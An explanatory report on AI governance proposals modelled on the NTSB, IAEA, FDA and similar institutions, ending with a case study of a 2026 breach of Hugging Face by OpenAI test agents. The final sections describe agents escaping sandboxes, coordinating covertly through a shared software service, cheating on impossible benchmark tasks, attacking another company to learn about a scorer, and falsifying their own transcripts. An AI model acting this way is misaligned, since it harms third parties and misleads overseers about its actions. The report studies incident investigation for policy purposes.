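# Historical Precedents in AI Governance Proposals: the NTSB, Confidential Reporting, the Hotline, the IAEA and the FDA

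## Which past institutions do AI proposals want to copy, and what does such a comparison claim?

Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) call for something like an older institution that people credit with making another danger manageable, such as air crashes, nuclear war or poisonous medicines. A past institution cited in this way is a precedent.

AI governance proposals often cite five precedents: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States; the confidential system through which American pilots report mistakes; the hotline between Washington and Moscow; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale.

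| Original institution | Began | Event that people usually credit | AI version | Who has proposed it (one example) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB | 1967 | No single crash; Congress was creating the Department of Transportation | A federal board that investigates AI incidents | Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | 1976 | Crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington, 1974 | Voluntary, anonymised reports of near misses | Senator Ed Markey, 2026 |
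| Washington–Moscow hotline | 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A direct line between governments for AI emergencies | A workshop of OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, 2023 |
| IAEA | 1957 | Atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | An international inspectorate for advanced AI | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, 2023 |
| FDA approval before sale | 1938, with stricter rules from 1962 | Deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937; thalidomide, 1961–62 | Official approval before a developer may release a model | Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, 2017 |

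These proposals use a few technical terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and specialised chips do most of it. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or exceeded its permissions. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

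A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some authors also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Defining the term by capability alone suits a discussion of precedents better, because people dispute how closely the danger from AI resembles older dangers.

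Several of the proposals date from 2026 because of AI agents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Arnold and Llerena responded in an article for the *Guardian*, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports at length. They objected that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that, as far as they knew, no one had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They named the NTSB as their model.

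Other proposals borrow from past institutions without saying so, or at least without the press mentioning it. Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to subpoena witnesses. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the president would appoint five members for five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, and that the board would not assign legal fault. Johnson's article never mentions the NTSB, but the NTSB has the same number of members, term length and party limit. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the bill also includes voluntary, anonymised reporting of near misses, which broadly resembles the pilots' confidential reporting system.

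Some reporting schemes don't fit the precedent of pilots' voluntary reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, covered in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. A legal duty on companies works differently from voluntary reporting, so a good record for one is weak evidence that the other would succeed.

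### The form of the argument

Written out, an argument from precedent runs like this:

- Institution X reduced danger A.
- AI resembles A in the relevant respects.
- So a copy of X would reduce the danger from AI.

Evidence that an institution reduced a past problem does not show that a similar institution would work for AI. The NTSB determines the probable causes of accidents and issues recommendations to prevent more of them, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Even if this work made flying safer, a board for AI could make AI safer in the same way only if its investigators could find out why a model acted as it did, and we cannot learn from aviation history whether they could.

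The comparison therefore depends mainly on the claim that AI resembles the original setting in the relevant respects. This report calls those respects preconditions, meaning facts about the original setting without which the institution would not have worked.

A proposal can easily argue that AI resembles an earlier technology without checking whether the conditions that made the earlier institution possible also hold for AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that they commonly cite the same similarities: both technologies could transform societies, have civilian and military uses, began in scientific breakthroughs and matter to the rivalry of great powers. They often base the comparison on the scale of the possible harm. The same literature concedes that those conditions differ for AI, which is software and not a physical material, and which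 advances very fast. Private companies lead its development, compliance is hard to verify, and governments do not agree on the risks.

The similarities mostly concern the danger, while the differences mostly concern the means of controlling it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the institution, because a large danger is a good reason to want inspectors but no reason to expect that they would find anything they could inspect.

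The same difficulty arises in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper that compares AI with drugs and aircraft. The paper grants that the harms are physical in aviation and medicine but "systemic" in AI, and argues that the reason to regulate is still to prevent irreparable consequences before they spread. That may well be right, but such a broad rationale supports regulation in general and gives no reason to prefer approval before sale to an accident board, or either of them to lawsuits after the fact.

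Critics of the comparisons have to pass the same test, and they do not always do so. A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI has none. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes the claim about nuclear technology in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where the line lay, and that states had to negotiate it. If so, the IAEA never depended on a line inherent in the technology, and the lack of one in AI is a weaker objection than the critics suppose.

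The historical claim is still open to doubt. In the works Hatz reviewed, she cites Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that there is only one case to learn from. We cannot observe, for example, how the Cold War would have gone without the IAEA. Advocates may also have chosen all five institutions because they succeeded, and checking for this bias would require comparing them with institutions that failed. Even if every historical claim in the table is true, applying it to AI requires a separate argument.

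### Evidence, design and persuasion

People cite precedents as evidence that a copy would work, as a source of design ideas, or to persuade others. How closely a precedent must resemble the AI case depends on which of these purposes it serves.

Using a precedent as evidence is the most demanding use, since it needs the whole argument above to hold. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) is a fairly pure example. It draws "evidence-based lessons" from the regulation of aviation, biotechnology and the internet, and concludes that flexible, gradual rules made with industry have often let new industries thrive, while extreme or hasty ones can do damage. Its examples include the Chicago Convention of 1944, which set common rules for international air travel. The position paper on fundamental rights cites another aviation precedent, the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which centralised safety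 oversight in one federal agency, and concludes that regulation and innovation do not conflict. These conclusions do not strictly contradict each other, but one paper uses aviation to warn against heavy rules and the other uses it to argue for firm ones, which suggests that the conclusions depend a good deal on which episode is chosen.

A precedent can meet a much lower standard and still be useful as a source of design ideas. Arnold and Llerena borrow the NTSB's subpoena power, its freedom to confer with employees and hire outside experts, and the duty of aircraft operators to preserve wreckage and records. They add limits of their own, such as clear triggers for opening an investigation and legal protection for some confidential information. The precedent gives the designer a starting point, but each part can be judged on its own merits. A duty to preserve records after an AI incident,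 for example, would be no more or less sensible if the NTSB had never existed.

Hatz's main finding supports this looser use. She argues that much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology does not seek a template, in reply to critics who often dismiss such comparisons because the two technologies differ so much. Some authors borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that rival states could deter each other from seizing dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues draw one from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. They conclude from the Soviet rejection that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

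Hatz's defence works better for the borrowed concepts than for the warnings. A concept only has to help people think clearly, and it can do that by showing where two cases differ. A warning is a prediction, so it depends on the cases being alike. To conclude from the Baruch Plan that an unequal AI agreement would fail, one has to believe that today's governments would judge it roughly as the Soviet Union judged the plan. Hatz allows that these functions benefit from "some minimal commonality", but warnings seem to need rather more than that.

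A comparison meant to persuade needs the least similarity between the two cases, because it only has to change what an audience thinks is possible or normal. Röhrlich recalls that Altman cited the IAEA before the US Senate in May 2023 as a historical precedent for regulating a technology. Arnold and Llerena remind readers that government investigators with legal powers turn up when planes crash, trains derail or chemical plants explode, which makes the lack of an investigator for AI look like an oversight. Both uses are legitimate. Hatz sees a real benefit in how nuclear history widens the range of policies people will discuss: Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control of atomic energy, so similar ideas for AI need not sound absurd.

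The risk is that listeners infer more from a comparison than it shows. The existence of the IAEA proves that states can agree to an international inspectorate, but a listener may take it as proof that one would work for AI. Speakers can also have interests of their own. Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA, offered to share civilian nuclear technology and to prevent the spread of the bomb. Röhrlich adds that it was also an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military uses.

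### Seven preconditions

Judging a precedent as evidence requires a list of what the original institutions depended on. The checklist below is this reference's own, not a standard test from the literature. Its examples only illustrate what each item means.

1. **Causes can be established.** The NTSB traced the collision near Washington in January 2025 to a federal decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, as Free Malaysia Today's *US lawmakers propose comprehensive aviation safety bill after fatal crash* (2026) reported.
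2. **Few actors must take part.** The hotline of 1963 needed the consent of two governments.
3. **A fix is available.** Equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft already exists, and the NTSB has recommended it since 2008, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026).
4. **There is something that can be counted or withheld.** Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a drug regulator can refuse permission to sell.
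5. **Those who must take part gain by it.** "Atoms for Peace" held out civilian nuclear technology to states that joined.
6. **Someone with power acts on the findings.** The same locator equipment was still not compulsory for all aircraft in February 2026, and in July the NTSB was pressing Congress to reconcile rival House and Senate bills, as Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reported.
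7. **Failures are visible and small enough to learn from.** An air crash leaves wreckage and survivors' families who demand an explanation, and other aircraft go on flying; a nuclear war might leave nobody to draw the lesson.

The five institutions depend on the seven items to different degrees. A hotline involves no counting, and it can be useful before anyone knows the cause of a crisis. For an accident board, the first item is almost indispensable, and whether its work makes any difference depends on the sixth. An inspectorate depends heavily on the fourth. A score out of seven would therefore be pointless, because the same missing item can defeat one proposal without affecting another.

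A missing precondition does not rule out a comparison permanently, because designers may find a substitute. Hatz's review describes how Sastry and colleagues suggest that computing chips could play a role similar to that of fissile material in nuclear control, since chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Baker, also covered in the review, thinks that verifying an AI treaty might become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods and institutions in advance. On that view, some preconditions that AI lacks today could still be built, and a proposal that relies on them has to include the work of building them.

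## How does the NTSB find the cause of an accident and get it fixed?

The NTSB was at first part of the Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which cut the board's ties to the department, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The NTSB has explained that it needed independence because it often has to investigate whether one of the department's agencies helped cause an accident. In aviation that agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It writes and enforces the rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, while the NTSB can only recommend changes, according to Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work*.

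The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 shows why this separation matters, because the board named the FAA first among the causes. An Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River at 8:48 p.m. on 29 January, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

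### Collecting the evidence

The NTSB keeps a watch officer on duty around the clock to take reports of accidents. Its staff had joined the FBI, the police and the fire service at a command post on the runway before six on the morning after the collision, according to its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). If the collision had turned out to be a crime, the police or the FBI would have taken over as lead, under the rules in the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*.

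After a major accident, the board sends a "go team" of specialists to the site under one investigator-in-charge. According to the NTSB, each of its investigators leads a working group on one subject, and the other members come from the "parties" to the investigation, which are organisations with technical knowledge of the aircraft or the operation. The collision investigation had 13 groups, on subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026). A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from up to a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

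Under this party system, organisations that may have caused an accident help to investigate it. The law makes the FAA a party, and the NTSB chooses the others. For the collision, the NTSB invited PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, the helicopter's maker Sikorsky, GE Aerospace, the Army and the air traffic controllers' union. The NTSB accepts the conflict of interest because it considers the system the most effective way to investigate.

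The NTSB limits the parties' role. Party status gives an organisation no rights, and the NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone pursuing a claim. The parties check each group's factual report for accuracy before it goes into a public docket, an open file on the case. They don't help write the analysis. They may propose findings, but those also go into the public docket, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

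A party can still withhold information. Investigators asked the FAA why it had lowered the grade of the airport's control tower in 2018. The change affected pay and, according to a former manager, drove experienced controllers away. The NTSB reports that the FAA refused to answer, saying the request was outside the scope of the investigation.

The physical evidence was easier to obtain. Army and Navy teams surveyed the river with sonar and divers, and salvage crews brought more than 90 per cent of the aeroplane to a secure hangar. The aeroplane's cockpit sound and flight data recorders were both intact. The helicopter's recorder also survived, but it was not designed to log position or time. Investigators worked out the timing by matching the moment of impact in its data with the same moment on the aeroplane's recorder.

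The recordings revealed something that the controller could not have known. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as chair of the board, sets out the sequence:

- About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording, because of poor radio reception.
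- The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which means that the pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear by eye. The controller approved.
- About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone key at that moment, which blocked the instruction for 0.8 seconds.
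- The instructor pilot again reported the jet in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

Anyone listening only to the tower's side would have heard a clear instruction and a crew that ignored it.

### From evidence to probable cause

The board spent much of its analysis ruling out possible causes. It found that the pilots and controllers were qualified, healthy and probably not tired, that neither aircraft had a mechanical fault, and that the weather was good. It also ruled out a shortage of controllers. The tower was below its staffing target, but enough people were on duty that evening for one controller to handle the helicopters and another the aeroplanes. The supervisor had kept the two jobs combined, so a single controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency about 90 seconds before the collision.

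An alarm did warn him, about 26 seconds before the aircraft collided. Controllers told investigators that they often heard such alarms, sometimes for aircraft that were already flying away from each other. Radar data show five separate alarms in the final 18 minutes.

Besides examining the roles of a busy controller and a helicopter crew that failed to keep clear, the NTSB asked why helicopters were flying beneath a landing path at all. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board said that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport and had not acted on warnings from its own local controllers.

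After a three-day public hearing in the summer of 2025, the board members met in public on 27 January 2026 and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. They also adopted a probable cause, the board's formal finding of why the accident happened. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists several causes in that finding, beginning with the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review it or act on advice. The finding then lists the air traffic system's reliance on pilots' eyesight, the helicopter crew, the tower team, and the Army, which had not made its pilots aware of how far their altimeters could be wrong.

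The board does not decide who is legally at fault, though its wording reads like blame. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*, drawing on federal regulations, explains that the board's investigations are fact-finding proceedings with no opposing sides. Federal law also bars courts from admitting the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. This makes the party system easier to sustain, because an airline has less reason to hold back its experts if no lawyer can read the board's conclusions to a jury. Airlines still have reason to fear lawsuits, because anyone, including the families' lawyers, can read the facts in the public docket.

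### Advice without orders

The NTSB has no authority to regulate transport or start enforcement action. As with the separation of 1974, the logic is that a board that wrote safety rules would eventually have to investigate an accident its own rules had helped cause. Lacking this authority also leaves the board free to recommend what it thinks safest, while the FAA and Congress have to consider the cost.

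The board can make recommendations long before it determines the cause of an accident. On 11 March 2025, less than six weeks after the collision, it urged the FAA to close the relevant stretch of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same runway in the opposite direction. The NTSB reports that the FAA has since abolished the route. Controllers are no longer allowed to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to WPXI's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*.

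Of the 50 later recommendations, 33 went to the FAA and eight to the Army. In its letters of February 2026, the NTSB asked for a reply within 90 days. One of the 33 repeats advice the board has given since 2008, that aircraft in busy airspace should carry ADS-B In, locator equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. These aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out, which sends the broadcasts. The NTSB says a collision-avoidance system using ADS-B In could have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, more than twice the notice the tower's alarm gave the controller.

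The dispute in Congress was partly about the armed forces. WPXI reported that the Army helicopter had its ADS-B Out switched off. Ground stations can relay the radar position of an aircraft that isn't broadcasting, but a receiver is more dependable when every aircraft nearby transmits. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill needed a two-thirds majority in the House under a fast-track procedure and fell one vote short after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In April 2026 the House passed a rival bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 votes to 10.

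On 14 September 2026 the NTSB said that 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations were unacceptable. The board uses this label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that the board thinks inadequate, or acts too slowly (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not said whether it would write a rule requiring ADS-B In. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, had said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The FAA also pointed to work it had done, including completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities and reviews under way in six. The NTSB did not label the other 22 responses unacceptable, but the FAA has not necessarily finished the work they cover.

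On 17 November the leaders of the House and Senate transport committees announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft that carry ADS-B Out, as AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reported. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft and did not yet have the text of a bill, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*. The FAA had redrawn the helicopter routes within a year of the collision, but a requirement for owners to install new equipment was still not law 18 years after the board first asked for it.

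A National Academies committee found that the FAA had not consistently used its safety data to spot new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked, as AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* reported in November. The committee's equipment proposals were less sweeping than the NTSB's. It favoured existing alerting technology for small private aircraft and the development of more capable systems for helicopters and larger aeroplanes.

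### How often do others take the advice?

The collision is one notorious case. By 30 September 2025 the board had issued 15,682 recommendations since its founding, of which 1,143 were still open, according to its budget request. The board can close a recommendation that the recipient has refused, so the other 93 per cent cannot all be counted as successes, and these totals do not give a long-run acceptance rate.

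The figures for a single year are more specific, but not very encouraging:

| Year to 30 September 2025 | All transport | Aviation only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New recommendations issued | 138 | 46 |
| Recommendations closed as acceptably carried out | 79 | 18 |

One year is weak evidence, since many recommendations take years to carry out and most of those closed in 2025 were issued earlier. But the backlog does show that a recommendation can stay open for a long time.

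Even a high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the changes prevented any crashes, and the board itself decides which responses are acceptable. The NTSB says many safety features in today's aircraft, cars and trains began as its recommendations. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how many of them manufacturers and regulators would have adopted anyway.

### What the method depends on

A board for AI incidents would need some equivalent of several things that air crash investigators usually have. The first is a record of what happened. The law requires airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash, so nobody has to decide afterwards what to preserve. The collision also shows that a record's usefulness depends on what designers choose to include. Without the aeroplane's recorder, investigators would have found it much harder to work out the timing of the helicopter's data.

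Investigators also need physical evidence that they can examine independently of the people involved. The damage to both aircraft matched a collision in flight followed by impact with water. Engineers found no sign of an earlier failure in either wreck, so investigators did not have to rely on what the airline, the Army or the manufacturers told them.

Investigators use written procedures and earlier research to interpret what they find. The FAA's manual tells controllers to inform the second crew about the first when two aircraft are converging, so investigators could compare what the controller did with what he should have done. They could also draw on experiments in which expert controllers' average time to notice an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

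Aviation also has relatively few aircraft types, and every aircraft of one type follows an approved design, so a fault in one is a reason to check the rest. The NTSB reports that after the collision, Sikorsky warned all operators of two versions of the Black Hawk in writing that mounts for external equipment could affect the altitude shown to the pilot.

Finally, someone must be able to order a repair across a whole fleet. The FAA can require equipment on every civil aircraft that uses a given airspace, as it has done with ADS-B Out. That power makes the NTSB's advice worth giving, but for years the FAA did not use it to require ADS-B In.

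## Could an accident board find the cause of an AI incident?

Air crash investigators can usually recover the wreckage and understand what they find in it. An accident board for AI would need to obtain and understand computer records and trained models. People who propose such a board have written much more about getting this evidence than about understanding it.

### What the proposals would let a board do

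About ten years ago, Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. He wanted independent oversight to include reviewing plans before a system goes into use, monitoring it while it runs, and analyzing what happened after a disaster. He has also argued that designers should build automated systems to keep records like those of a flight recorder, so that investigators have good evidence. He seems to assume that a good enough record would show experts why the system failed. That is reasonable for a program that people wrote line by line, but a large trained model has no faulty line for an investigator to find.

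Alejandro Ortega's 2025 study draws on how the United States handles incidents in aviation, civilian nuclear power and risky biological research. He proposes that developers be required to report incidents to a government agency, which would then help change their safety and security procedures. This goes well beyond the NTSB's powers, since the NTSB can only recommend changes. Ortega justifies each part of his proposal by comparing it to an existing regime, and he groups AI with the other industries because all of them could threaten national security. That shared danger is a good reason to investigate AI incidents, but we can't infer from it that the agency would know which procedure to change.

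The 2026 proposals focus on access to evidence. The boards proposed by Arnold and Llerena and by Senator Markey's bill would both have subpoena power. This would address a real obstacle, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The proposals leave open whether investigators could explain a model's behaviour once they had the files.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work, or at least review it. METR addressed the proposal to the companies themselves, so it depends on their consent.

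### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to apply the NTSB's method to computer security. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order calling for a Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security then set up. Its members included federal officials and people from private companies.

The board published three reports. The first was about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of other programs. The second was about Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into several large companies. The third, in 2024, was about how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's online service.

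The Microsoft report is the best evidence that such a board can be useful. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate, and Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board never established how the hackers had obtained the digital key that let them in, because Microsoft did not know either, but it could still judge the organisation with some confidence.

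The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power and relied on companies to volunteer what they knew. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for that power and did not get it. Some of the board's private-sector members worked for firms with a stake in the outcome. The deputy chair, for example, was a Google executive, and another member took her place for the review of Microsoft, a competitor. The NTSB lets interested companies help gather facts but keeps them out of the analysis, whereas people with industry jobs helped write the Cyber Safety Review Board's conclusions. Recusal could remove only the most obvious conflicts.

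The Cyber Safety Review Board did not control its own agenda. President Biden's executive order required it to start with SolarWinds, a campaign in which hackers entered federal agencies through a software update, but the Department of Homeland Security assigned it Log4j instead. Soon after President Trump began his second term, the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including this board, which was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. The new administration could do this without asking Congress because the board was created by executive order, whereas the NTSB is protected by statute.

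The subpoenas and fixed terms in Markey's bill would correct several of these faults. But subpoenas would not have helped with the missing key, because a company can't hand over a record it doesn't have.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach?

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer test, because AI agents carried it out and outside researchers read the agents' reasoning within weeks. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from other systems. Agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, got into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

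Hugging Face investigated first. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

OpenAI had the opposite problem, since it held the agents' records but did not know they had attacked anyone. On 19 July it received an alert about strange activity on its own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files the next day and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. The two companies identified the intruder only by comparing evidence.

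OpenAI then investigated with help from outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings.

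The three authors spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The terms of the work differed sharply from those of an NTSB investigation:

- The agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the incident.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July.
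- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The authors state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it in the text. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings. An NTSB investigator does not have that worry, because an airline cannot decline an investigation.

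In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader praised the work but denied that the report was independent, and asked for "NTSB-level access" in future. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited the investigators back twice when their first access proved too narrow. Both points seem right to me, but the second also shows how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to invite them back.

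### Why did the agents attack?

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in late July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for test solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues found a less direct reason for the agents' behavior.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw does not allow this in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

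OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found that they could leave notes in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 of them used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

The agents could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check the transcripts of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never turned on such a check. The agents still spent days trying to defeat it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

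The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many showed more than one motive. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. An AI model classified the motives and the authors had no time to check its work closely, so the exact shares are uncertain. The first explanation was probably incomplete rather than wrong.

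The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to do so.

OpenAI's report points to possible earlier causes in training. The company had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while agents had access to an earlier unauthorised message board and to the internet. The model may have learned during that training that such shortcuts work, but the timing alone does not prove it.

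### What the investigators could not settle

METR had called for investigations of both an agent's motives and their origin in training. The agreement with OpenAI covered only the motives, not how the behaviour arose, how to correct it, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took assignments from one another, but the investigators could not pursue this.

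The investigators also could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026). That was a sensible precaution against another breach, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations on the model.

The company's own decisions were also outside the investigation. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the shared software service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI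 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

In its probable cause for the Potomac collision, the NTSB put the FAA's failure to act on warnings near the top. METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask whether OpenAI had also failed to act on warnings, so the public has to rely largely on the company's own account of its mistakes.

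The investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them, even for the questions they could ask. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held only about 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity. On the third visit OpenAI supplied more, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

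On that third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had falsified some of their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had tampered with the system that carries out its commands, so that the transcript showed a false result. The investigators did not see any agent alter a transcript afterwards. The examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents seem to have meant to fool the scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. Without the third invitation, their report might not have mentioned successful tampering.

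The quantity of material was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

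### Is an AI incident easier to investigate than a crash?

An AI incident is in some ways easier to investigate than a plane crash. The Hugging Face investigators had over a thousand detailed records of what agents did, along with their chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Crash investigators have no similar record of a pilot's reasoning, because a cockpit recorder captures only what pilots say aloud.

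Investigators can also, in principle, rerun a model and change one thing at a time. They could give the same agents only solvable tasks, or tell them that nobody would check their transcripts, and see whether they still tried to break out. Air crash investigators cannot repeat a fatal approach with the same crew. OpenAI moved the main model to restricted storage, so a board with legal powers might be able to order such experiments under strict isolation.

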